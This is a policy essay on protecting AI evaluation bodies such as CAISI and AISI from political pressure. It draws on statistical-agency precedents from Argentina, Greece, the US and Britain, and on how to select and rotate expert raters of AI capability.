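A government has more ways to influence a measuring body than a company does. A company can withhold its next model, but a minister can cut the body's budget, replace its director, move its staff to another department or tell it not to publish. Ministers also care about the results. A government that has promised to support its AI industry may not want to publish a poor score for a domestic model, and a security ministry that has been slow to prepare may not want the public to know how good the models are at hacking.

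Official statisticians have worked under political pressure for decades, because voters judge governments on unemployment and inflation. They have developed five main protections: a legal mandate, a head whom ministers cannot dismiss over a result, release dates fixed in advance, limits on who can see the figures before release, and a regulator separate from the people who produce them.

### How the protections work

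A legal mandate is a legislature's instruction to an agency to produce statistics, so a minister who dislikes a series cannot simply cancel it. Britain's Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007 created the UK Statistics Authority, which oversees the ONS and answers to Parliament rather than to a minister. In the United States, Statistical Policy Directive No. 1, issued by the White House budget office in 2014, requires federal statistical agencies to be relevant, accurate and objective and to protect the confidentiality of survey respondents. It also requires the departments above them to support this work. Congress wrote the same duties into a law that took effect in 2019.

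The European statistics code gives the head of a statistical agency sole responsibility for methods and for the content and timing of releases. Since 2015, EU law has also barred dismissing a head for reasons that compromise the agency's professional independence. American law gives weaker protection. The commissioner of labour statistics serves for four years "unless sooner removed", and the president has the power to remove the commissioner.

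Fixed release dates stop a government from holding back a bad figure until after an election. Britain's code of practice for statistics asks producers to announce the exact date at least four weeks ahead where they can, so the public can see when a release is late.

Seeing a figure before publication gives ministers time to prepare a response, but also time to leak it, distract from it or pressure the people who produced it. On the morning of 1 June 2018, President Trump, who had seen the monthly jobs figures the night before, posted that he was looking forward to them. Bond traders inferred that the figures were good and traded on that more than an hour before publication. A federal rule barred officials from commenting until an hour after publication. In Britain, ministers can still see many departments' statistics up to 24 hours early, but the ONS ended this practice for its own figures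 in July 2017.

The regulator checks whether producers follow the code and can report breaches publicly. Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation does this, although the same board oversees both it and the ONS. The American equivalent, the chief statistician, works in the White House budget office, so the president's staff enforce the rules that protect statisticians from presidential interference.

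### Argentina's inflation figures

At the end of January 2007, the Argentine government removed Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the consumer price index at INDEC, the national statistics institute. The commerce secretary, Guillermo Moreno, had been pressing her staff over the index and wanted the names of the shops where they collected prices, although the law kept those names secret. Over the following years, INDEC reported inflation of about 8 to 10% a year, while private economists estimated it at more than 20%.

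Outsiders could check Argentina's official inflation figure because prices are public. The economist Alberto Cavallo collected supermarket prices from the internet between 2007 and 2011 and found average annual inflation of about 20%, against the official 8%. The gap saved the government a lot of money, because it had issued bonds whose value rose with the official index. Over four years, 8% inflation raises an index by 36% and 20% inflation raises it by 107%, so bondholders would have received about two-thirds of what they were due under accurate figures.

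In 2011 Argentina's government fined private economists for publishing their own inflation estimates. Opposition members of Congress, who had immunity, then published an average of those estimates each month. The Economist dropped INDEC's inflation figures in February 2012, and a year later the International Monetary Fund (IMF) censured Argentina for inaccurate data, the first time it had done this to any country. A new government took office in December 2015, declared a statistical emergency and stopped publishing the price index for about six months while INDEC rebuilt it. INDEC's first new poverty figure, published in September 2016, was 32.2%, compared with 4.7% in its last one, in 2013. The IMF lifted the censure in November 2016, nearly ten years after Bevacqua's removal.

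INDEC, Argentina's statistics agency, had a legal mandate and kept publishing every month, but neither protected its figures from political interference. The government could dismiss the agency's head at will, and the country had no statistical regulator outside the government.

### The prosecution of Andreas Georgiou

Greece had the opposite problem. A statistician there got into trouble over figures that outside checks supported. In 2009 the Greek government's estimate of that year's budget deficit jumped from 3.7% of national income to 12.5%, and the European Commission found that political interference had damaged the country's statistics. Greece passed a law in 2010 to make its statistical agency, ELSTAT, independent. Andreas Georgiou, who had worked at the IMF, took charge that August. In November he raised the estimate of the 2009 deficit from 13.6% to 15.4%. Eurostat, the EU's statistical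 office, published the figure without reservations, which it had often been unwilling to do with earlier Greek data.

A member of ELSTAT's board accused Georgiou of inflating the deficit to justify harsher spending cuts, and prosecutors charged him in 2013. The accusation did not fit the dates well, since Greece had agreed to its first bailout in May 2010, before he took the job. Prosecutors kept reviving the main charge after courts dropped it, until 2019. In August 2017 an Athens court gave Georgiou a suspended two-year sentence on the lesser charge of sending the figures to Eurostat without a vote by ELSTAT's board. Greece's Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 2018. In March 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the proceedings had been unfair, because the Greek court had not explained why it refused to refer a question of European law to the EU's court.

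The conviction punished Georgiou for deciding on the figures himself, as the European code told him to do. He had a legal mandate and a fixed term, which he completed in 2015. He also had the support of the EU's statistical office, which could confirm his figures but could not stop a Greek prosecutor. He lacked legal protection for decisions made in good faith, and that protection would have needed to last after he left the job.

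### The dismissal of Erika McEntarfer

On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added 73,000 jobs in July, and cut its earlier estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. Within hours President Trump announced he was dismissing the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and said, without offering evidence, that the figures were rigged to make him look bad. McEntarfer had taken the job in early 2024 after the Senate confirmed her by 86 votes to 8. Her predecessor William Beach, whom Trump had appointed in his first term, called the accusation groundless and pointed out that commissioners do not see the figures until the staff have finished them.

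The president had the legal power to dismiss her, and an administration could reasonably have wanted new leadership to reduce such large revisions. But Trump dismissed her on the day the result was published and gave the result itself as his reason. He then nominated E.J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation who had suggested suspending the monthly jobs report, but withdrew the nomination at the end of September.

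The dismissal does not seem to have distorted the figures. The bureau's deputy commissioner took over, and the next report, on 5 September, was worse for the president. It showed only 22,000 new jobs in August and revised June's small gain to a loss. Hundreds of career staff produce the figures using published methods, so the results do not depend on one person at the top. The dismissal may still have done harm that does not appear in the published figures, because every future commissioner knows that reporting bad numbers can get them fired.

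| Protection | Argentina | Greece | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | In place, but the government controlled INDEC | In place from 2010 | In place, and the series continued |
| Secure head | Missing | Fixed term, but no protection from prosecution | Missing |
| Fixed release dates | Kept, with false figures | Kept | Kept, so the bad figure came out on time |
| Limits on early sight | Would not have helped | Not at issue | Officials saw the figures early but could not change them |
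| Separate regulator | None in Argentina | Eurostat confirmed the figures but could not stop the courts | None outside the executive branch |

Published methods and a large permanent staff may have protected the American figures better than any rule about the commissioner. This is discouraging for AI testing, which has few staff and keeps some of its methods secret. Outsiders also cannot check its results independently, as they can check inflation figures by collecting prices online.

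### The halt at CAISI

CAISI has none of the five protections. No statute requires it to publish, and neither did its agreements with companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, did not provide for public transparency about testing. The White House could therefore stop the centre from publishing without breaking any law or contract.

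The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June 2026, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the account. The officials, who included the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, were worried that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI would continue testing models and sharing its findings inside the government. A White House spokeswoman replied only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

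The halt followed two other interventions that spring. In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without giving a reason. Unlike McEntarfer, Burns had no time to publish anything the White House might dislike, but the removal shows how little security the post offers. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since.

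Some of the objections came from the president's own party. On 30 June the Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He agrees that the security risks are real, but argues mainly on commercial grounds that American developers and test designers learn from CAISI's findings and that businesses need its warnings about Chinese models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

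### What CAISI published afterwards

Despite the halt, CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 and its joint assessment with AISI of Kimi K3, both Chinese models, in July. The first has a cover date of 8 July but quotes a stock market value from 17 July, so it probably came out at least nine days after the cover date. NIST posted the second on 23 July. By 8 November the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

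American models still appeared in these reports. CAISI published scores for three of them, but only as a comparison for GLM-5.2. On the hacking test ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Claude Mythos Preview, one of the three, scored 57%. The table left out Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the Anthropic models that the government had forced off the market in June, though CAISI may have finished its comparison tests before those two models came out.

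Both July reports found that a Chinese model trailed the best American ones. The findings are probably right, and AISI put its name to one of them. The problem is the choice of what to publish. If an institute publishes its assessments of foreign models but not of domestic ones, readers will get a flattering picture of the domestic industry even if every published assessment is accurate.

Outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI chose these two models for security reasons or to help American companies. A security official might have made the same choice, because anyone could download GLM-5.2, so attackers could already find out what it did well, and CAISI owed the model's developer no confidentiality. If CAISI had a calendar that committed it to assessing every leading model, outsiders would at least have reason to ask about a missing report. Without one, they cannot know whether CAISI withheld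 a report, delayed it or never wrote it.

### Executive Order 14409

CAISI's silence was meant to accommodate Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. According to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified process for testing how good AI models are at hacking, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic spying and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The commerce secretary, who is responsible for CAISI, has only a consulting role, through the head of NIST. People familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal that some officials believed the order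 gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

The order also called for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model qualifies, and give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer's "trusted partners" receive it. The developer and the government together choose these partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and the partners get the model early to strengthen their defences. The order rules out using any of this to create a compulsory licence.

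The process could find dangerous abilities before criminals do, and the Congressional Research Service compares it with how governments treat lasers and other technologies with both civilian and military uses. The service also notes that developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks. Gathering details of unreleased models in federal computer systems would also make those systems a more attractive target.

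"Voluntary" may understate the pressure on companies. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export-control powers against Anthropic. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), part of the non-profit's lawsuit against the government, alleges that Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply and had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* reports that officials feared users could get around Fable 5's safeguards, so a capability score does not seem to have triggered the controls. But a company that has lost its best products for more than two weeks will feel pressure to agree to the government's next voluntary request.

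### The unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August that the framework was finished, but would not release it. An official acknowledged that it was unclassified, but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reports that only companies taking part would see the details, and that it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which the government would be testing, had already reviewed a draft. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objects to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

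CBS News found that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. By then Protect Democracy had sued to obtain it under the Freedom of Information Act. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to hand over the main documents despite a September agreement with the group.

Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the government replied on 30 October that it had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and was withholding every page. One record was the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government cited three exemptions for it, including one for classified information. That exemption is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, unless officials had already classified part of the document or did so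 later. A court may eventually decide whether the exemptions apply, but several generations of models could go through the review process before then.

### The case for secrecy

Much of the case for secrecy is sound. If the NSA published its hacking tests, developers could train models on them, and the tests would stop working. Publishing the software flaws a model had exploited would help criminals. A hostile government could use even a bare score to identify the model most worth stealing.

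Publishing the threshold would also cause trouble, because developers could aim just below it. Companies may also share more with an agency that does not publish what it learns, and operators of hospitals and power grids need time to fix weaknesses before the public learns about them. In the letter, Budd acknowledges the danger that foreign governments will steal American AI technology.

These arguments justify hiding the test questions, the attack methods and perhaps the exact threshold. They also justify delaying a result while defenders prepare. They apply much less clearly to seven pages of procedure or the names of the participating companies. CAISI published hacking results for three American models in July, after the halt, which suggests that general scores can be safe to publish. AISI has published such results for leading American models throughout the year, and the attackers who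 matter most can test a released model themselves.

If a result is too dangerous to publish, a measuring body could announce that it has withheld one. It would name the model and the official who ordered the delay and give a date for reviewing the decision, without disclosing the score. A reviewer with security clearance could then confirm that officials withheld the result because it was dangerous rather than embarrassing. Officials could still abuse this rule, but they would have to do it openly and more than once.

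### Who checks the NSA's tests

The Federation of American Scientists makes a different objection to the order. The NSA director both sets the standard and rules on whether a model meets it, and no outsider with the technical knowledge to catch a mistake sees the work.

Mistakes are likely even if everyone involved is honest. OpenAI reported the faulty checks in SWE-bench Verified about a year and a half after it released the test, although researchers around the world had been using it throughout. A classified test has far fewer users, so its faults could go unnoticed for longer.

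The remaining errors will probably also favor the developer, as they do when a company checks a draft report about its own model. The order lets the NSA share its assessments with developers, and a developer that wants to avoid the extra review has no reason to report an error that makes its model look weak at hacking. These errors are more dangerous than the opposite kind because a model that should have had a 30-day review would not get one.

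The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres to assess the standards. It suggests MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already have secure buildings, cleared staff and government contracts. Security agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, a programme in which outside assessors examine cloud services for the federal government. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. It accepts that another layer of review would take time and money but considers this manageable.

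This would catch many technical errors but do less against political pressure, because the centres depend on government sponsors, above all the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. Lincoln Laboratory could tell the NSA that a test was faulty but could not easily tell the public. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress and has staff with security clearances, would be a useful addition. It could report to congressional committees in secret and publish a short statement on whether the process was working.

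### Why a threshold puts pressure on the score

Suppose a model solves 52 of 100 hacking tasks, and the threshold for extra review is 51%. The developer shows that four of the solved tasks were faulty, so the testers drop them. The score falls to 48 out of 96, or 50%, and the model avoids review. That change would hardly matter in a series that tracks progress over several years, but near a threshold it can be worth a month of sales. People will therefore work hard to find faulty tasks among those the model solved, and nobody will look as hard at the 48 it failed.

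The pressure can also come from inside the government. An official who wants to help a favoured company, or punish one that has fallen out with the White House, needs to change the score by only a point or two, and if the test is classified, outsiders can examine little of it.

Argentina had sold securities that paid out only if economic growth passed a set rate. In 2014 its statistics agency, INDEC, put the previous year's growth at 3%, just below the rate of about 3.2% that would have triggered a payment. In 2023 a London court ruled that Argentina owed some holders about €1.3 billion.

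Attaching legal consequences to a measure can stop statisticians from improving it. Britain's Retail Prices Index overstates inflation, typically by nearly a percentage point a year, and lost its status as a National Statistic in 2013. But the government pays interest on some of its bonds according to the index, so the Act of 2007 gave the chancellor a veto over changes that would seriously hurt the holders of certain bonds. In 2019 the Statistics Authority asked to fix the index, but the chancellor refused, and the change will not take effect until 2030. If an AI test determined which models companies could sell, its designers might find it just as hard to fix.

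Separating measurement from decision-making reduces political pressure on the measuring body, though it cannot remove it. In Britain, the Treasury sets the inflation target, the ONS measures prices and the Bank of England sets interest rates. A chancellor who wants lower rates gains little by pressuring the ONS, because the Bank looks at many other figures. For AI, a measuring body could publish scores with their margins of error, and a security agency could set thresholds in advance and decide what to do when a model crosses one. The agency should use several tests and its own intelligence, so that no single score determines its decision.

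The usual objection is that a body with no say in decisions is easy to ignore. Transformer argues that the American system for vetting models has little influence on what happens, and that this is how the administration could push CAISI aside. One answer is to require officials to explain how they respond to a bad result. When British inflation misses its target by more than one percentage point, the governor of the Bank of England has to write an open letter to the chancellor explaining why and what the Bank will do. Similarly, a security agency could be required to state, within a few weeks of a worrying result, whether it had acted. The measuring body would get attention, and a company would have less reason to fight over a score that triggers a statement than over one that takes its product off the market.

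The United States has been moving away from such independence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported on 12 October that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited the two men to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department for the move and wanted the centre's leaders closer to where the government makes AI decisions.

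ABC News reports that some people think this could bring the centre more prominence and money, which would help such a small office. Critics fear that officials will change or soften its findings to please the industry. Both could happen. Cairncross was among the officials who reportedly told the centre to stop publishing, so giving him more control over its staff makes it less likely that he will have to answer a finding he did not want.

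### AISI inside the Cabinet Office

On paper, AISI is hardly better protected. It has no statute of its own, no fixed calendar and no legal limit on which ministers or officials see its results or how early. In July 2026 the prime minister moved it from one department to another without needing a vote in Parliament, and a successor could close it the same way. Its directors have no more job security than other senior officials.

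In practice AISI has had much more freedom than CAISI. It published results for closed American models all year and disclosed its own security incident within about a week of discovering it. In November its directors sent the prime minister a warning that he later quoted in public. It helps that AISI has about eight times CAISI's budget and more than 100 technical staff, because a minister cannot replace that many specialists quickly.

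AISI's political position has been easier because most of the companies it tests are American, so a harsh result does little political harm to a British minister. Its position would be harder if it found a serious fault in a model from Google DeepMind, which is based in London and has a partnership with the government, or in a system the government had just bought for the health service. AISI's good record shows that recent ministers have chosen not to interfere, but no rule requires future ministers to do the same.

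Britain could add some protection without creating a new institution. The Act of 2007 defines official statistics to include figures that any government department produces, so AISI's time horizons arguably qualify already, although AISI publishes them as research. The government could declare one regular series, such as the hacking results at a fixed token budget, to be an official statistic. The code of practice would then require AISI to announce release dates in advance and let a senior statistician decide what to publish. The Office for Statistics Regulation could also criticise a minister who misused the figures. AISI's other research, including anything too dangerous to publish, could stay outside the code.

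The rules on who sees results early would need an exception, because the officials who protect hospital computers should hear about a dangerous model at once, whereas a finance minister can wait until the morning of publication for the inflation figure. AISI could tell those officials immediately but withhold the figures from ministers and press officers until the day before release. It could also publish a list of everyone who saw the figures before release.

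Even if AISI's measurements were official statistics, a determined government could still cut its budget or remove its director. To prevent this, AISI would need an act of Parliament that gave the director a fixed term, required ministers to explain any dismissal to Parliament, and protected staff from being sued or prosecuted over figures they had produced in good faith.

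## Choosing and rotating experts

A measuring body needs people for three jobs. Raters judge how capable AI is, for example by placing it on one of the OECD's five-level scales. Authors and reviewers assess published evidence and write reports about it, as scientists do for the IPCC. Permanent technical staff build and run the tests and keep the records. A chemist at an AI company might be a valuable reviewer but should not rate that company's model. The jobs also suit different lengths of service. A panel of raters needs some turnover to bring in fresh views, while a testing team that loses too many people may be unable to repeat its tests.

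### The OECD's raters

Before the OECD built its scales, it asked computer scientists whether AI could pass a test written for adults. The test, part of the Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies (PIAAC), covers everyday reading and mathematics. In 2016, 11 computer scientists met for two days and answered yes, no or maybe to whether AI could solve each question. *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023) describes how the OECD repeated the exercise in 2021 with six of the original experts and five newcomers, most of them recommended by the first group. They rated 57 literacy and 56 numeracy questions online over two weeks, then met by video for four hours.

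Both panels had to imagine a research team with a year and $1 million to adapt existing AI methods to the test. The OECD counted a question as answerable by AI if most experts with a definite opinion thought the team's system would get it right. On this measure, AI's literacy score rose from 55% in 2016 to 80% in 2021. Its numeracy score fell by 14 percentage points to about two-thirds, a decline the OECD called implausible.

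The 11 experts disagreed so strongly about numeracy that in September 2022 the OECD brought in four specialists in mathematical reasoning, who disagreed too. Of the 15, five thought AI could answer at most a fifth of the questions, and four thought it could answer at least four-fifths. The average majority was 62%, or about nine votes to six, so the result of such a vote would have flipped if two experts in the majority had changed their minds.

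Much of the disagreement was about the task rather than AI. One numeracy question shows a salesperson's mileage log and asks for the expenses due for the last trip. Some experts said AI could answer it, because a team could train a system to read tables like that one. Others said it couldn't, because they thought the same system should also handle the maps, graphs and pictures in the other 55 questions. The four specialists had clearer instructions on this point, but they differed over the imaginary year of preparation. Three counted the progress they expected during that year, while the fourth rated AI as it was then. All four agreed that AI could not yet pass the whole test but soon would.

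The OECD published each expert's average, so outsiders can compare the six returning experts with themselves.

| Expert | Numeracy questions AI could answer, 2016 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Ernest Davis | 19% | 48% |
| Kenneth Forbus | 51% | 98% |
| Arthur Graesser | 21% | 59% |
| Jerry Hobbs | 98% | 95% |
| Vasile Rus | 70% | 2% |
| Jim Spohrer | 91% | 98% |
| Average | 58% | 67% |

Among these six, the average and the majority verdict rose at every level of difficulty, whereas the full panels had shown a fall. In literacy, the six recorded a gain of 37 points, compared with 25 for the full panels. A minister's impression of five years of AI progress would therefore have depended heavily on which experts' ratings the OECD counted.

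New members cannot be the whole explanation, though. Rus went from 70% to 2% because he assumed a much more general system in the second round. The average of the other five rose by 24 points, compared with 8 when he is included.

### What the OECD changed

The OECD first tried to improve the task by giving later raters sample questions and a description of the skills each test measures. It also asked them to describe a single AI system that could attempt the whole test. The experts understood the task better, but their scores still varied widely. In their review of these experiments, Baret, Révai and colleagues found that experts often agreed in discussion about what AI could do but then gave quite different scores.

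The project also tested whether it could recruit many more raters, using science questions from PISA. It contacted 170 experienced computer scientists, and 44 replied to the first message. The project randomly divided these 44 into four groups and offered each group a different reward. Eighteen finished the survey, including more than half of those offered €800 and fewer than one in five of those offered only co-authorship of a report. Some experts in industry were uneasy about taking part because they were bound by business secrecy.

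Recruiting expert raters is harder than paying them. Thirty raters at €800 each would cost €24,000 a round, which is manageable. But at the OECD's recruitment rate, a body that wanted ten new raters would have to approach about 95 experts every round.

Baret and colleagues concluded that regularly surveying a large panel would be very difficult and perhaps infeasible. The OECD moved to published test results as its main evidence and asked experts to interpret them. This was sensible because the raters had already been relying on their memory of those results. But the OECD still needs expert judgement where no good tests exist, so choosing the raters remains a problem, though a smaller one.

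### The monthly survey

In 2025 the OECD announced an expert survey to cover abilities that public benchmarks miss. It planned to recruit the experts that year and question them monthly from 2026. It modeled the survey on a panel of economists run by the University of Chicago, whose members say whether they agree with a short statement and how confident they are. Chicago publishes the answers under the economists' names, so readers can see who has changed their mind and who is new.

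There is no public sign that the OECD's survey had started by December 2026. The survey was not one of the OECD's two stated priorities for the year, and the project's public work in 2026, such as the OECD conference session *AI's Implications for work* (2026), was mainly about occupations. The OECD may have begun recruiting without announcing it, but a minister could not yet use any results.

A monthly panel is possible. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes one that the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025 with 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. They mostly make forecasts, whereas the OECD wants to know what AI can do now, but the recruitment and workload are similar.

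The forecasts also show the risk of treating an expert median as a measurement. The median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, but GPT-6 Astra scored well above that on the test's hardest tier in September 2026. A large panel reduces the effect of individual mistakes, but not of mistakes that most of the field shares.

### When new raters look like new AI

Some raters are more severe than others. If a severe rater replaces a lenient one, the average falls even though AI has not changed. The effect can be large in a small panel. In the OECD's second numeracy exercise, the experts' individual averages had a standard deviation of roughly 30 points. If a body drew two separate panels of 11 from such a group, the panels' averages would typically differ by about 13 points by chance (30 × √(2/11)), which is almost as large as the fall the OECD found.

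Raters also change over time, so keeping the same experts permanently does not solve the problem. Medical Xpress (2018) describes a study by O'Connor and Cheema of a televised dance contest, in which the judges' average scores rose steadily over 20 seasons. Greater skill among the dancers did not explain the rise. O'Connor and Cheema also examined 991 university course sections and found that instructors gave higher grades the more often they had taught a course. If the members of a panel rating AI systems became more generous in this way, the panel would report progress that had not happened.

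Household surveys deal with a similar problem by replacing people gradually. The US Current Population Survey, the source of the American unemployment rate, interviews each household for four months, leaves it alone for eight, then interviews it for another four. The sample has eight groups. Each month one group joins for the first time and another returns after its break, so the other six, or three quarters of the sample, carry over from the month before. Half the sample was also interviewed in the same month a year earlier.

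The statisticians use this overlap to make a second estimate. They take last month's figure and add the change among households present in both months, then combine the result with the current month's ordinary estimate.

The American survey also shows that newcomers answer differently. In the first half of 2014, unemployment was about 7.5% among people in their first month of interviews and 6.1% among those in their last. The gap barely distorts the trend as long as it stays the same size, because every month has the same mix of new and experienced respondents. A panel of AI raters should likewise replace the same share of its members every time. If it replaces two people one year and 15 the next, the change in the mix will alter the trend.

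### A worked example

Suppose 30 raters estimate what percentage of a fixed list of office tasks the best current AI can do. After each round, new raters replace a third of them, so each rater serves for three rounds. Everyone also rates some anchor cases, which are records of older AI systems attempting the same tasks. The records never change, so any change in the ratings they receive must come from the raters.

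| Group | Current AI, round 1 | Current AI, round 2 | Anchor cases, round 1 | Anchor cases, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 who stay | 48 | 56 | 57 | 60 |
| 10 who leave | 54 | – | 63 | – |
| 10 who join | – | 44 | – | 50 |
| Whole panel | 50 | 52 | 59 | 57 |

The whole panel's average rose by only 2 points, from 50 to 52, but the 20 people who took part in both rounds raised their ratings by 8 points. They also rated the unchanged anchor cases 3 points higher than in the first round, so they had become a little more generous. The best estimate of the change in AI capability is therefore 8 minus 3, or 5 points, and the published series should go from 50 to 55.

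The newcomers and the experts who stayed more or less agree about current AI, although the newcomers' rating was 44 and the others' was 56. The newcomers are 10 points more severe on the anchor cases, and adding 10 points to their rating gives 54. If the corrected figure had been 75, the newcomers might have known about a development the others had missed, or they might have misread the task, and the body would have needed to ask them before publishing. In round 3 the newcomers will have earlier ratings of their own and can help measure the change.

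The body needs many anchors. If a single rating is typically off by 20 points at random, ten newcomers rating 20 cases each give an average with a standard error of 1.4 points, small enough to detect a 10-point difference in severity. With only two cases each, the standard error would be about 4.5 points. The set also needs some fairly recent systems, since a rater might be harsh about old chatbots and generous about modern agents. Raters may also remember their earlier answers, so the body should replace a few cases each round.

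None of these measures can make up for a vague question. Among the OECD's six returning experts, changes in numeracy ratings ranged from a 47-point rise to a 68-point fall, with a standard deviation of about 42. If 20 returning raters varied as much, their average change would have a standard error of 9.4 points. Two entirely separate panels of 30, with the 30-point spread of opinion described above, would have a slightly smaller standard error of 7.7 points. Bringing experts back is valuable only when they answer the same question in both rounds. It would help if they rated named systems that already exist, on a stated date, instead of imagining what a team could build in a year.

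### Choosing authors

A panel of authors does not produce a single number, so changing its members is less likely to create a false trend. The main risks are that the authors miss some of the evidence or that readers do not trust them.

Governments and observer organisations nominate scientists for each IPCC report. The IPCC's Bureau, a group of scientists whom governments elect for each cycle, chooses among the nominees. The IPCC's rules call for a range of expertise and views, a balance of regions and sexes, and a mix of people with and without IPCC experience. For the sixth assessment, the Bureau chose 721 experts in 2018, and 53% of them were new to the IPCC. For the seventh, it chose 664 experts from 3,771 nominees in 2025. These experts came from 111 countries. About 51% were from developing countries or economies in transition, up from 44% in the previous cycle, and 46% were women,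 up from 33%.

Replacing about half the authors each time brings in new research without losing everyone who knows how an assessment works. Regional balance makes governments more willing to accept the findings, and local experts know about evidence that others overlook. This balance is harder to achieve in AI, where a few companies in the United States and China employ many of the people who understand the newest models. Government nomination may also exclude good scientists whose governments dislike their views.

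In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC after errors in its 2007 report came to light. At the time the IPCC's chair could serve two terms of about six years each. The council thought 12 years was too long for a fast-moving and contested field, and recommended limiting the chair and working-group co-chairs to a single assessment. It also wanted clearer criteria for choosing authors and a strict conflict-of-interest policy covering leaders, authors, review editors and staff.

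The IPCC adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in 2011, but the chair at the time, Rajendra Pachauri, stayed until 2015. Term limits are easier to introduce before anyone holds the job. The policy usefully distinguishes scientists who stand to gain from a finding, who have a conflict, from those who merely hold strong views. The IPCC handles strong views by putting people who disagree on the same team. An AI panel could apply the same rule to researchers who have publicly predicted catastrophe or dismissed the idea.

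More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate the advisory panel for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but independent experts write the report and decide what it says. This gives governments a formal voice without letting them choose the writers. The arrangement relies heavily on Yoshua Bengio, who has chaired every edition.

Below the chair, the report has a good way of bringing in new people while keeping their predecessors' knowledge. Sören Mindermann and Daniel Privitera led the writing of the 2025 edition, and others led the 2026 edition. Mindermann and Privitera advised Bengio from February to July 2025 while he planned the new edition, then became consultants to the team. The new writers could ask them why they had worded a finding a certain way, without having to defend it.

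The UN's panel has firmer rules. Its 40 members serve three-year terms, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. UN employees cannot join, and members must disclose conflicts of interest. The nationality limit keeps any one country from dominating the panel, but it also allows only two Americans, even though most of the leading developers are in the United States. The panel can make up for this by taking evidence from non-members.

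The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) came out in July, after the panel's members took up their posts in February, so a completely new group can work quickly. The greater difficulty may come in 2029, when all 40 terms end together. If the General Assembly appointed 40 new people, the panel would lose all its experienced members at once. The Assembly could avoid this by reappointing some members for one more year and others for two, so that about a third of the seats came up for appointment each year from then on.

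A term limit of one IPCC assessment cycle, about six years, would be far too long for the chair of an AI panel, because it would cover six annual reports and many generations of models. A chair might reasonably serve for three or four years, with a deputy who has already worked on at least one report.

### Staff at AISI and CAISI

In June 2023 the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce, which became AISI, had one full-time researcher on frontier AI. AISI now has more than 100 technical staff. It hired quickly partly because its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, knew the field, and partly because it could pay more than most of the civil service. It has advertised technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000, including a special allowance for technical skills. AI companies still pay much more. Anthropic has advertised research engineering jobs in London at £250,000 or more, so AISI depends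 on people who find the work important or want access to models they could not otherwise test.

AISI has changed leaders several times in three years. Oliver Ilott, a career civil servant, was its first director. Adam Beaumont, who came from the intelligence agency GCHQ, later ran it on an interim basis, and Henry de Zoete was chief executive by the end of 2026. The technical leadership was steadier, because Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, formerly of OpenAI, both joined early and were still in senior posts in late 2025. Their staying probably did more for the continuity of AISI's tests than a permanent director would have, because they understood how the tests worked.

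CAISI has been less stable in both ways. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, about a year after her appointment, and soon joined Anthropic. The centre went through two more heads in 2026, and the administration then planned to move three of its senior officials to the White House. A small office that loses three senior people at once could lose the only people who know why it chose a particular test or setting.

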